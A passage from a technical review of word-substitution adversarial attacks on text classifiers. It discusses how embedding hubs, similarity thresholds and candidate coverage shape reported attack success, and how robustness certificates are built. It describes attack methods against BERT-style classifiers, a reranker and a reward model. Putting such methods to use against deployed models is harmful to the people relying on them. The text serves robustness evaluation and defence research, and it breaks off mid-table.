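Chiang and Lee also scored how well cosine similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other substitutes, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The score was at least 0.90 against random words, but 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.433 against other forms of the same word, which were often closer to the original than its synonyms. Accordingly, a stricter version of TextFooler, with a cosine limit of 0.9, makes changes such as "vote" to "voted" and "market" to "marketed". These results fit the prediction that a strict limit keeps unrelated hubs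 out. But the test used random words, and a hub is harder to filter than a random word because it is closer to the words whose nearest-neighbour lists include it.

Both Hauser and colleagues and Chiang and Lee give TextFooler's usual limit as 0.5, but Berger and colleagues give 0.7. Two studies of TextFooler may therefore have differed greatly in how often hubs could serve as substitutes.

### What people choose instead

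People don't search neighbour lists, so their substitutions can be compared with those of automated attacks. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to fool RoBERTa by changing single words in film reviews while keeping the text natural and its meaning intact. The workers saw the classifier's response after each change. They succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews, compared with 99.4% for TextFooler, but needed only 10.9 queries on average for a successful example.

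When other readers judged the results, only 58% of the successful human examples kept their original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. That 93% is far higher than the 4% estimated by Hauser and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. A long review can remain obviously negative even if several of its words have become nonsense.

In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) analysed the examples that had kept their sentiment. The second column below gives the average difference in log frequency, converted to a ratio, and the third gives the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) in counter-fitted embeddings.

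| Source | Original word more frequent by a factor of | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| GENETIC | 4.5 | 0.44 |
| BAE | 7.4 | 0.69 |
| SememePSO | 11 | 0.66 |
| TextFooler | 12 | 0.57 |

SememePSO is the attack earlier called PSO. The comparison with GENETIC is the most informative, because GENETIC's substitutes were about as close to the originals as the human ones but considerably rarer. A close substitute evidently doesn't have to be rare. People may think of common words first, while a table lists common and rare neighbours together. But people also can't try hundreds of candidates to find the obscure word that a classifier handles worst, so the comparison doesn't show whether GENETIC's substitutes are rarer because of the table or because of the classifier.

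The distances also call for some caution. About a quarter of the human pairs included a word with no counter-fitted vector. TextFooler's average distance of 0.57 corresponds to a cosine of 0.43, which is below both of the attack's reported limits, so the attack and the analysis may have used different versions of the vectors.

### Words that flip labels anywhere

A word can also recur because it is good at fooling the classifier. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, measured this with a quantity they call single-word flip capability:

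κ(w) = share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces one of their words, at whichever position works

Calculating κ doesn't require a neighbour list, so w may be completely unrelated to the word it replaces. Xu and colleagues computed κ for every item in the vocabulary of a BERT classifier by trying each one at every position, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for news items and 115 for film reviews. The average κ was about 9% for the news and 16% for the reviews. The top 0.1% of words could flip as many as 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews. The word "online", for instance, repeatedly made the classifier label business articles as technology news.

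Their attack then uses only the 50 words with the highest κ and changes one word per text. It made BERT misclassify 82.7% of the news items and 93.5% of the film reviews, with an altered text counted only if it stayed similar enough to the original by a sentence-level measure. The same few words keep turning up because the attack is limited to them, not because of hubness.

N_k depends on the embedding table and κ on the classifier, so training the classifier for another task can change every κ but leaves every N_k unchanged. A stray foreign preposition might be on thousands of neighbour lists but almost never change a label, which would make it a hub with a low κ. Conversely, "online" could change the labels of many business articles, but an attack like TextFooler would never try it in an article where it isn't a candidate for any word.

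In an attack that uses neighbour lists, how often a word appears in successful texts depends on how often the attack can try it and how often it works. Suppose a hub is a candidate at 1,000 positions in a test set and changes the label at 1% of them, while another word is a candidate at 25 positions and changes the label at 40% of them. Each word changes the label ten times, so a count of substitutes in the finished texts would be the same for both.

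The same caution applies to *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020), which found word-replacement rules that fool many different models. Such rules show that certain swaps work repeatedly, but a rule for replacing one particular word doesn't show that the same substitute works for many unrelated words.

### Hubs or weak classifiers?

The main alternative explanation to hubness is that classifiers handle rare words badly, so attacks end up with rare words whatever the shape of the embedding space. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for it in *Less is More*. They ran six attacks on three kinds of classifier and calculated the average training-set frequency of the words in each text before and after the attack. This average fell in 91% of successful examples, and the average frequency of two-word sequences fell in 94%.

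Sequences matter because a common word can still form an unusual phrase. In one example, "stunning" replaced "impressed". "Stunning" was more frequent in the training data, but the pairs it formed with the words on either side never occurred there.

These percentages would mean more with a baseline, because almost any swap puts a word next to neighbours it rarely has. Under RANDOM, single-word frequency also falls, even though the classifier plays no part in the choice. In a second, more convincing experiment, Lu and colleagues made random substitutions in IMDb reviews, lowering the frequency in some versions and raising it in others. The classifiers did about as well on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals, but worse on the lower-frequency ones. No attack had selected these words, so the difference points to a weakness in the classifiers.

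Training on low-frequency substitutions also helped. Choosing training examples by the frequency of word pairs raised average accuracy under attack on IMDb from 10.7% to 69.3%. The standard method, which looks for the substitutions that hurt the classifier most, raised it to 68.2%.

A classifier's weakness to rare words seems to affect an attack's choice of substitutes more for some classifiers than for others. RANDOM and PRIORITIZED replace equally common words and draw on the same synonyms, so any difference between their substitutes comes from the classifier. Against the LSTM on IMDb, the typical frequency of a substitute was 33 with RANDOM and 16 with PRIORITIZED, which chooses the most damaging synonym. Against RoBERTa, the figures were 30 and 37. Weakness to rare words therefore explains part of the LSTM's result, but for RoBERTa the available synonyms explain the whole gap.

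The rival explanation thus has experimental support that the hub explanation lacks, though both could be true. The table could determine which words an attack can try, and the classifier could determine which of those it keeps. Mozes and colleagues tried to restrict their attacks to equally frequent substitutes, and the attacks became much weaker. That result doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because the restriction also left fewer candidates.

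Researchers could make a first measurement with existing data. The public collection that Chiang and Lee analysed contains 5,885 successful TextFooler attacks on news items, with about nine changed words each, or some 53,000 substitutions. Researchers could count how often each substitute occurs, compute its N_50 in the table that the attack used, and check whether a small group of hubs accounts for a large share of the substitutions.

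To find out why the same words recur, the researchers would also need the candidates that the attack did not choose. At each changed position, they could compare the chosen word with the average candidate that survived the filters. If the chosen words are consistently rarer, the classifier's weakness on rare words contributes to the repetition. If an attacker who picks at random from the same candidates repeats the same words just as often, the repetition comes from which candidates are available. To separate the effect of N_k on the available candidates from that of word frequency, the researchers would need to compare words that are equally common in the training data but differ in N_k.

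The most direct test would change one component at a time. If hubs cause the repetition, the recurring substitutes should change when the attack uses a different embedding table and stay much the same when it targets a different classifier. If the classifier's weakness causes it, training the classifier on more examples of the recurring words should make the attack stop using them, even though their N_k hasn't changed.

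## How does an uneven supply of candidates change a model's reported vulnerability?

The same classifier can appear robust or highly vulnerable depending on which substitutes an attack may use. Berger and colleagues attacked one BERT model, trained on short film reviews, using the same search method under three sets of substitution rules. The attacks succeeded on 20.6%, 84.6% and 100% of the reviews. These differences came from the rules, although people usually read an attack success rate as a fact about the model.

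### One classifier under three sets of rules

The strict rules came from *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020). They require a cosine of at least 0.9, the same part of speech and a BERTScore of at least 0.9 for the whole text. The lax rules lower the cosine and BERTScore limits to 0.7. The third setting has no filters, so the attack may use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted table.

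Berger and colleagues ran the same tests on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the percentage success rates of seven of their methods.

| Method | Reviews, strict | Reviews, lax | Reviews, no filters | SNLI, strict | SNLI, lax | SNLI, no filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
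| Greedy search | 20.6 | 84.6 | 100 | 19.9 | 89.1 | 100 |
| Beam search | 21.8 | 90.2 | 100 | 20.1 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Word ranking | 17.0 | 78.8 | 99.8 | 18.7 | 88.4 | 100 |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4 | 60.5 | 97.9 | 21.2 | 81.7 | 98.1 |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3 | 36.1 | 78.3 | 11.6 | 57.2 | 81.0 |
| Random neighbour | 11.5 | 33.6 | 68.3 | 10.1 | 47.3 | 70.0 |
| Closest neighbour | 11.1 | 27.0 | 55.5 | 7.9 | 32.0 | 58.0 |

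Greedy search tries every permitted substitution at every position, makes the most damaging one and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the eight best versions of the text at each step. Word ranking is TextFooler's method. DiscreteZOO, which Berger and colleagues designed, samples some of a word's neighbours to estimate which direction in the embedding space will do the most damage. The last three methods visit the words in random order and try one permitted neighbour of each, without comparing candidates. One tries the farthest neighbour, one a random neighbour and one the closest.

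Under the strict rules, it hardly matters which neighbour these simple methods pick in the film reviews, since their results differ by about as much as repeated runs of one method. Words that have any neighbour at a cosine of 0.9 have fewer than three on average, so the closest and the farthest are often the same word. Without filters, the methods choose from 50 neighbours, and picking the farthest rather than the closest adds 23 percentage points. On SNLI, the choice makes some difference even under the strict rules.

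The closest-neighbour method comes nearest to isolating the effect of coverage. If a word already has a substitute under the strict rules, this method will often pick the same one under looser rules, so it gains little from longer candidate lists. Its success rate on the reviews still rose from 11.1% to 27.0% and then to 55.5% as the rules loosened. Much of that rise probably came from words that previously had no permitted substitute.

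The number of queries supports the same conclusion. The attack submits one altered text for each word it can replace, and its average rose from 5.4 queries per review to 8.8 and then 13.1. The number of replaceable words must have risen even more, because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, so it leaves more words untried when it succeeds more often.

Removing the filters also makes every word on a 50-neighbour list a candidate, so a hub can be tried as a substitute for any word whose list it appears on. Berger and colleagues don't report which substitutes succeeded, so it is unclear how much hubs contributed to the 100% result.

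### Which limit made the difference?

The rise from 20.6% to 84.6% reflects more than coverage, because the lax rules loosened two limits. Lowering the cosine limit from 0.9 to 0.7 gives more words a candidate. Lowering the BERTScore limit by the same amount also allows substitutions that the sentence check would have blocked, even for words that already had candidates.

An earlier experiment by Morris and colleagues helps to separate the two. To set limits that match human judgement, they asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the words. For whole sentences, they tested similarity limits between 0.95 and 0.99 and chose 0.98, where judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. With these limits and an added grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on five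 data sets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

Next, they removed one check at a time. The table gives the success rates in per cent. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, and the other three data sets contain reviews.

| Checks in use | Yelp | IMDb | Short film reviews | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.3 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 7.2 |
| No grammar check | 5.8 | 15.0 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 9.0 |
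| No sentence limit | 22.9 | 45.0 | 28.7 | 44.4 | 31.2 |
| No word limit | 74.6 | 87.1 | 52.9 | 82.7 | 69.8 |

The word limit restricts the attack most on every data set, but the sentence limit also has a large effect. Both probably contributed to the jump that Berger and colleagues found. How much each contributed is uncertain, because Morris and colleagues used a different sentence measure and removed the limits rather than lowering them to 0.7.

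Even the last row of the table mixes two effects. Without a word limit, isolated words gain their first candidates, so more words can be replaced, and words that already had a few candidates gain dozens more to choose from. Either effect can help an attack.

The number of neighbours, k, mainly affects how many substitutes an attack can choose from. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) varied k while keeping the other limits fixed. It tested five attacks on BERT, using news items and film reviews. Three took substitutes from the k nearest neighbours in a GloVe table, BERT-Attack used a masked language model, and the fifth generated k misspellings.

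BERT's accuracy fell as k grew, but by less with each increase, and it was nearly flat beyond about 50. Li and colleagues therefore set k to 50 for the rest of their study. They describe no limit on the distance between words, so every word with a vector has k neighbours to try. If an attack also has a strict distance limit, accuracy should level off at a much smaller k, because most words have far fewer than 50 neighbours within the limit.

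### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much coverage alone can do. Suppose that a text has three influential words, meaning words on which the classifier's decision depends. Each has a candidate with probability c. If the attack can replace a word, doing so changes the label with probability 0.5, and all these events are independent. The attack then gets past any one word with probability 0.5c, and

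success rate = 1 − (1 − 0.5c)³

The success rate is 35% when c = 0.27 and 83% when c = 0.9. The model is equally fragile at both values, because replacing an influential word changes the label half the time in both cases.

In the counter-fitted vocabulary, 27% of words have a neighbour at a cosine of 0.9. This section uses that figure only as an example of low coverage.

Leaving out the texts in which the attack can't replace any influential word shrinks the gap in success rate between c = 0.27 and c = 0.9 from 48 points to 26. At c = 0.27 these make up 39% of the texts, and the success rate on the rest is 58%. At c = 0.9 they make up only 0.1%, so the rate stays at 83%. Some gap remains because the other texts still differ in how many words the attack can replace.

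| Replaceable influential words | Chance of success | Share of texts, c = 0.27 | Share of texts, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 38.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 43.2% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 75% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 2.0% | 72.9% |

The correction removes only the texts in the first row. The remaining texts have an average of 1.3 replaceable influential words at the lower coverage and 2.7 at the higher one.

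The success rate also depends on how evenly the candidates are spread over the texts. If c still averages 0.27 but is 0.54 in half the texts and zero in the other half, the overall success rate drops from 35% to 31%. In the extreme case, where the attack can replace all three influential words in 27% of the texts and none in the rest, it succeeds on only 24% of all texts. The rate drops because a second candidate position in a text adds less to the chance of success than the first. A real test set could have this unevenness if some texts consist largely of everyday words and others are full of names and technical terms.

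Longer texts are easier to attack. With ten influential words instead of three, a coverage of 0.27 gives a success rate of 77%. This may be one reason greedy search did better on long Yelp reviews (39.5%) than on short film reviews (20.6%) under the strict rules in Yoo and colleagues' experiments. The two sets of reviews also differ in other ways, however.

### When an attack has nothing to try

An attack can fail because the model withstood every substitution or because there were hardly any to try. A success rate counts both as failures, so a shortage of candidates can easily be mistaken for robustness.

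Morris and colleagues show ten attempted attacks on film reviews, chosen at random. TextFooler succeeded on nine of them under its original limits and on one under stricter limits. In the eight reviews where the limits made the difference, the model was just as fragile as before, but the stricter limits had removed the substitutes that worked. For example, TextFooler had reversed the model's verdict on one review by changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". The stricter limits rightly exclude this substitution because it changes the meaning, but excluding it doesn't show how the model would respond to a good synonym for "hardly".

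The review that survived both versions compares the film *Naqoyqatsi* with its predecessors *Koyaanisqatsi* and *Powaqqatsi*. These titles are unlikely to be in a table of 65,713 words, so the attack probably couldn't replace them. If the classifier relied on them, the failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. But the classifier may equally have relied on ordinary words such as "cinematic", for which the attack had substitutes, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

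Berger and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a low success rate. They consider the model brittle because a choice of about three very similar words is often enough to change the label. By this reading, a 20.6% success rate is high for an attack with so few candidate words.

### Comparing models and languages

Unequal coverage can make the more robust of two models look more vulnerable. The model in the worked example changes its label half the time when an attack replaces an influential word, and at a coverage of 0.27 its reported vulnerability is 35%. A second model changes its label only 20% of the time, but at a coverage of 0.9 its reported vulnerability is 45%.

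The supply of candidates can easily differ between languages, because each has its own embedding table and synonym lists. In Arabic, for example, a single written word can carry tense, number and gender as well as its basic meaning, so a table of whole words needs many more entries to cover the same amount of text. A low attack success rate in such a language might mean that the model is robust or that the table has too few entries to supply enough candidates.

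Testing two models on the same texts with the same candidates removes only part of this problem. The models may depend on different words, and the table may list substitutes for the words that influence one model but not for those that influence the other.

In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) trained five models to classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative and attacked them in several ways. One attack replaced influential words with predictions from AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, used as a masked language model. Another replaced only conjunctions. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell.

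| Model | Masked-model substitutes | Conjunction swaps |
|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 13 | 58 |
| CaMeLBERT | 24.3 | 21.5 |
| MARBERT | 39 | 1.5 |
| mBERT | 39.2 | 4 |
| XLM-T | 44 | 39 |

AraBERT was the most robust of the five models against the first attack and the least robust against the second. It may have had an advantage in the first, because that attack used substitutes that AraBERT had rated as plausible. MARBERT lost 39 points under one attack and almost nothing under the other. Ranking the models by either attack alone would have been misleading, because each attack tests only the words for which it has substitutes.

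Comparisons between defences have a similar weakness. Some defences train a classifier to withstand substitutions from a list of synonyms, and their developers often test them with an attack that uses the same list. Li and colleagues measured how much sharing the list helps three such defences. The table shows a BERT classifier's accuracy, in per cent, when TextFooler attacked it on news items.

| Defence | Different synonym lists | Same list as the attack |
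|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 |

A simpler defence, which adds attacked texts to the training data, reached 38.6%. It does better than all three methods when their synonym lists differ from the attacker's, but worse than all three when they use the attacker's list. It also has an advantage, because its developers need to know the attack to generate the training texts. Li and colleagues recommend testing defences that have no access to the attacker's synonyms, since a real attacker can use any list.

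### Credit for the search method

Many papers on attacks present a new search algorithm as their main contribution. If the algorithm is introduced with new rules for candidate words, a higher success rate may be due more to the rules than to the algorithm.

Morris and colleagues took the search algorithms from two of the best-known attacks, TextFooler and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, and ran both against BERT under the same limits. With TextFooler's original limits, TextFooler's search succeeded on 91.1% of film reviews and the genetic algorithm on 95.0%. With stricter limits, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic algorithm was slightly better both times, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries. Earlier results had suggested that TextFooler's search was better, because Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and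 colleagues had for the genetic algorithm. In the comparison by Morris and colleagues, changing the limits shifted the success rate by about 80 percentage points, while changing the algorithm shifted it by no more than four.

There is a simple reason why search matters so little when candidates are scarce. Yoo and colleagues give the number of altered versions of a text with W words, each of which has T substitutes:

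(T + 1)^W − 1

If each of 20 words has three substitutes, there are about 1.1 trillion altered versions of the text, and a clever search is useful. If only four of the words have three substitutes and the others have none, there are 255, and any reasonable method will examine a large share of them or find one that works.

Berger and colleagues noticed this from an odd result. They had hoped DiscreteZOO, adapted from a successful attack on image classifiers, would outperform existing methods. It samples neighbours at random, so its results should vary from run to run. But under the strict rules, its success rate on film reviews was the same in all three runs. It could sample up to ten neighbours of each word, but few words had that many, so it sampled every candidate each time.

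The results change when there are many candidates. Yoo and colleagues compared search methods for each of three sources of substitutes, keeping the filters fixed within each source. The figures are for BERT on short film reviews.

| Source of substitutes | Success of greedy search | Lowest and highest of all methods | Queries by greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 20.6% | 17.0% to 21.8% | 35 |
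| WordNet | 59.4% | 53.4% to 65.8% | 69 |
| HowNet | 78.6% | 48.8% to 82.4% | 214 |

Greedy search tries every candidate before each change, so the number of queries it makes roughly indicates how many candidates there were. The source with the most candidates had the highest success rate and the largest gap between the best and worst search methods, almost 34 points, so the choice of search algorithm can matter. The comparison between sources is imperfect because each had its own filters. Only the counter-fitted vectors had a limit on word similarity, and the WordNet attack used a different measure of sentence similarity from the other two.

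The old confusion persists in current work. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* compares GAversary, the genetic algorithm that looks up candidates near an estimated vector for the missing word, with two earlier attacks, BAE and A2T. On short film reviews, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it to 36.5% and A2T to 59.8%.

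The paper credits the genetic algorithm's "explorative power". But GAversary also has no limits on part of speech or similarity of meaning, and it changed about 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE and 12% for A2T. Its search may well be better, but testing that would require running all three searches with the same candidates and filters, as Yoo and colleagues recommended in 2020.

### If only true synonyms should count

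Defenders of strict thresholds can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a word-substitution attack is meant to change the classifier's prediction without changing what the text means to a reader. If a word has no true synonym, there is no fair substitution to test, and leaving the word alone is the correct result. By this argument, the 84.6% is the misleading figure, because many of the extra successes came from changing the meaning. Morris and colleagues take this view and conclude that models are "relatively robust" to the synonym attacks of the time once the substitutions have to preserve meaning and grammar.

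This is a strong argument against loosening the limits just to raise coverage, and people's low ratings of TextFooler's substitutes support it. An attack that changes "riveting" to "baffling" changes the opinion the text expresses, so the classifier may be right to change its prediction.

However, the argument relies on the words within the threshold being the true synonyms. A cosine limit of 0.9 removes most bad substitutes, but it also removes good ones because, as Chiang and Lee found, other forms of a word are often closer to it than its synonyms are.

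A low success rate under strict limits therefore shows only that the model usually withstands the few substitutions available from this table at this threshold. If those substitutions preserve the meaning, the rate is a lower bound on how often some meaning-preserving substitution would fool the model. The true figure could be much higher, particularly where the influential words have synonyms whose embeddings are too far away to meet the threshold.

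The two groups disagree partly because they have different purposes. Berger and colleagues consider the rules too strict because they leave search algorithms almost no substitutions to search through, which is a fair complaint about a benchmark for search algorithms. Morris and colleagues wanted valid examples, and for that purpose a few good substitutions are better than many bad ones.

### Tests of larger models

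The 2020 and 2021 experiments used BERT and other models that are small by current standards. Many recent tests of word substitution still use models of this size, including those of GAversary and the Arabic models. Tests of larger language models tend to draw substitutes from other sources.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested models that score texts. These included a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters, which sorts search results by relevance, and a reward model with 3 billion, which rates chatbot answers and helps to train other models. An attack succeeded if it moved an irrelevant passage to the top of the reranker's results or made the reward model score a worse answer above a better one.

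One attack took its substitutes from a masked language model, so every word had candidates. The attack kept the 16 best versions of a text at each step and could make up to 512 edits. It succeeded in 93.8% of attempts against the reranker and 99.3% against the reward model.

These rates are not comparable with the 20.6% for BERT, because the attack that produced them didn't have to preserve the meaning. In one example, 128 substitutions moved an irrelevant passage about trees to the top of the results for a question about caffeine, but by then much of the passage was about coffee.

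When nearly every attack succeeds, the success rate no longer distinguishes models, so Tamber and colleagues also counted the edits each success required. Training the reward model on several kinds of attack lowered the success rate only from 99.3% to 97.0%, but raised the average number of edits from 49 to 83. The training clearly helped, but most of the benefit shows up in the number of edits rather than the success rate.

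They also found that a small search budget can make a model look more robust than it is. In another test, they compared a model that had received this kind of training with one that had not. The trained model's advantage seemed much larger when the attack could make at most 128 edits and examine fewer versions at each step. A small budget thus distorts results much as a shortage of candidates does, since in both cases the attack fails after trying few options.

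Tamber and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably safer. Of three reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to attack. A shortage of substitutes can't explain this result, because the attacks didn't depend on a table with isolated words. But the study didn't test attacks that use counter-fitted synonyms, so its results don't show how the coverage of such a table would affect these models' apparent robustness.

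### Embedding dimension and attack success

Hubness tends to grow with the number of dimensions, so dimension might also affect attacks. Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) appear at first to have tested this in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*. They trained classifiers whose word vectors had between 100 and 1,100 dimensions, attacked each with a method based on TextFooler, and then ran the altered texts through all the other classifiers.

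On film reviews, the altered texts reduced the accuracy of their target classifier to between 22% and 33%, while the other classifiers still scored between 68% and 86%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that an attack works well only on a model with the same embedding dimension as its target, and they propose combining models of different dimensions as a defence.

The experiment lacks the comparison needed to support this conclusion. This kind of attack keeps adjusting a text until one particular classifier misclassifies it, so the resulting text might not fool any other classifier, even one with the same dimension. Chattopadhyay and colleagues didn't train a second classifier with the same dimension. If dimension were the cause, texts made for a model with 900 dimensions should also work better on a model with 950 than on one with 100. Accuracy was indeed lower with 950 dimensions (75%)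 than with 100 (81%), but it was 82% with 1,000 dimensions and 76% with 300, so there is no clear trend.

The study doesn't test hubness either. Chattopadhyay and colleagues changed the vectors that the classifiers read, but the attack always looked up its substitutes in counter-fitted vectors, so the neighbour lists, and therefore every word's N_k and threshold count, stayed the same. A test of hubness would have to attack a fixed classifier using several candidate tables whose neighbour counts are known.

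The results also don't suggest that more dimensions make a classifier easier to fool. On tweets, the attack lowered accuracy by 22 points with 100 dimensions and by 14 with 1,100. On film reviews, the losses were 68 and 65 points.

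## What does a robustness certificate cover when many words have no neighbours?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no combination of permitted substitutions changes the classifier's label for a given text. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better search might still have succeeded. But the certificate covers only the texts that the candidate sets allow, and there are very few of these when the original text is full of isolated words.

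### Counting the covered texts

A certificate covers the original text and all the altered versions that Yoo and colleagues' formula counts. If the n words of a text have c₁, c₂, …, c_n candidates, then

number of texts covered = (1 + c₁)(1 + c₂) … (1 + c_n)

If a text has 20 words and each has eight candidates, the certificate covers 9²⁰ texts, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. If only five of the 20 words have candidates, it covers 9⁵, or 59,049, and a computer could check them all. If no word has a candidate, the certificate covers only the original text.

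Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, report a median of 10³¹ permitted versions for the IMDb film reviews and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Even with this many versions, most of the words in a review can still have no permitted substitute. The rule allows at most eight candidates per word, so a review with 10³¹ versions has at least 33 replaceable words if each has eight candidates, and at most 103 if each has one. Some of these reviews are hundreds of words long.

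Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and the method proves safe from every permitted substitution. It is a lower bound on the true share of such texts, because the method can fail to find a proof for a safe text. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound, because the attack can miss a substitution that works. On 1,000 reviews, the best IMDb classifier of Jia and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy of 75.0% under a genetic attack, so the true share lies between the two. For the same kind of network with ordinary training, the bounds were 0.1% and 7.9%.

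### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues certify a text by drawing a box around the vectors of each word and its candidate substitutes. The box spans the lowest to the highest value in each dimension. They then calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that the classifier's internal numbers could take. They certify the text if the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case.

Suppose a word has the vector (x, y) = (1, 2) and its two candidates have (2, 1) and (1.5, 3). The smallest box containing all three runs from 1 to 2 in x and from 1 to 3 in y. Suppose also that the classifier labels a text favourable when 3x − y − 0.5 is positive. The three words score 0.5, 4.5 and 1.0, so no substitution changes the label. But the box also contains the point (1, 3), which belongs to no word and scores −0.5, so the method can't certify the text. If the word had no candidates, the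 box would shrink to the point (1, 2), and the text would be certified.

Crowded regions therefore tend to produce wide boxes and loose bounds, while isolated words add no uncertainty. To tighten the boxes, Jia and colleagues trained an extra layer that rearranges the word vectors before the method draws the boxes. Without it, they could not get certified accuracy above 52.2% on their development data. The bounds also get looser as the network gets deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become too loose to use with BERT.

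The candidates were the eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours within a maximum Euclidean distance. Jia and colleagues don't state that distance, but *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) gives it as 0.5. The "δ = 5" in Jia and colleagues' paper is a separate limit, used only during testing, for a language model that removes candidates that make the text much less probable.

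### Random substitution and overlapping neighbourhoods

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies a different kind of classifier. It makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random word from that word's pool, and returns the label that a model gives the copies most often. The method needs only the model's labels, so it works with any model, including BERT.

The pool is separate from the candidate set, which contains the words an attacker may substitute for the original. A word is a candidate if its cosine similarity with the original is at least 0.8 in a counter-fitted embedding table, and there is no limit on the number of candidates. To build the pool, Ye and colleagues collect every word that can be reached from the original by moving from candidate to candidate. They keep the 100 most similar to the original, or all of them if there are fewer.

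If an attacker replaces a word, the vote draws on the new word's pool instead. The more the two pools overlap, the less the vote can change. Let q be the smallest overlap between a word's pool and that of any of its candidates, as a share of the pool. For an attacker who may replace every word,

Q = 1 − q₁q₂ … q_n

and the text is certified if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than 2Q in the vote. With five replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.98, Q is 0.096 and the label needs a lead of about 19 percentage points. With 20 such words, it needs about 66.

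An isolated word has only itself in its pool, so its overlap is 1 and it doesn't raise the required lead. The same is true of a word in a group of up to 100 words, because all the members share one pool. Only words in larger groups make certification harder.

Choosing the pool size involves a trade-off. Ye and colleagues measured it on IMDb with a convolutional network (CNN), a small classifier that looks at short runs of words.

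| Maximum pool size | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered texts (%) | 88.47 | 88.48 | 88.09 | 84.83 | 67.54 |
| Certified accuracy (%) | 65.58 | 77.32 | 81.16 | 79.98 | 65.13 |

Larger pools overlap more, so the gap between the two rows shrinks from 23 points to about two. But they also bring in less similar words, which eventually make the text hard to classify. The 2022 paper on causal intervention also objects that SAFER's pools connect many unrelated words, and reports that SAFER's clean accuracy had to drop from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness. *Text-CRS* (2023) instead draws closer synonyms more often than distant ones.

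SAFER's certificates are also statistical, because Ye and colleagues estimate the vote from 5,000 random copies and accept a 1% risk of wrongly certifying a text.

### Bounds on slope and curvature

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, published in 2025, introduced a bound based on how steeply a classifier's output can change. *S-GBT*, from June 2026, adds a bound on how quickly that steepness itself can change. Let δ_j be the change in the j-th input number, M_j the steepest possible slope in that direction and T_jk the largest possible curvature. Then

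|change in output| ≤ Σ M_j|δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk|δ_j||δ_k|

If a word has no candidates, its vector can't change, so its δ values are all zero and it adds nothing to either sum.

M_j is the steepest slope anywhere in the permitted space, so the first sum is already a valid upper bound. The second sum can't be negative, so adding it can only loosen the bound. Training a classifier to have low curvature may still make it more robust, but the formula doesn't support the claim of a tighter guarantee.

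*S-GBT* gives as its main result a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on questions from Yahoo! Answers. This figure is the accuracy of a CNN under the PSO attack, not a certified accuracy in the usual sense. PSO takes its substitutes from HowNet rather than from the neighbour sets in the definition. The figure also counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so about 57% of all texts would still be labelled correctly under the attack.

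This affects the comparison with other defences. The figures *S-GBT* gives for four of them match those of Yang and colleagues to the decimal, and Yang and colleagues attacked randomly chosen texts, including any the classifier already got wrong. Measured that way, the best of the four kept 62.5% accuracy under the same attack, which is higher than 57%.

If the GloVe vectors were not scaled to length 1, the distance limit of 0.5 would also mean that a certificate covers almost nothing but the original text. Yang and colleagues report an average distance of 8.54 between words in their GloVe vectors, about 17 times the limit. The vectors in *S-GBT* may actually be counter-fitted, since Yang and colleagues use the same settings for counter-fitted vectors.

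The table sets the published figures beside their rules.

| Method | Candidates | Data and classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
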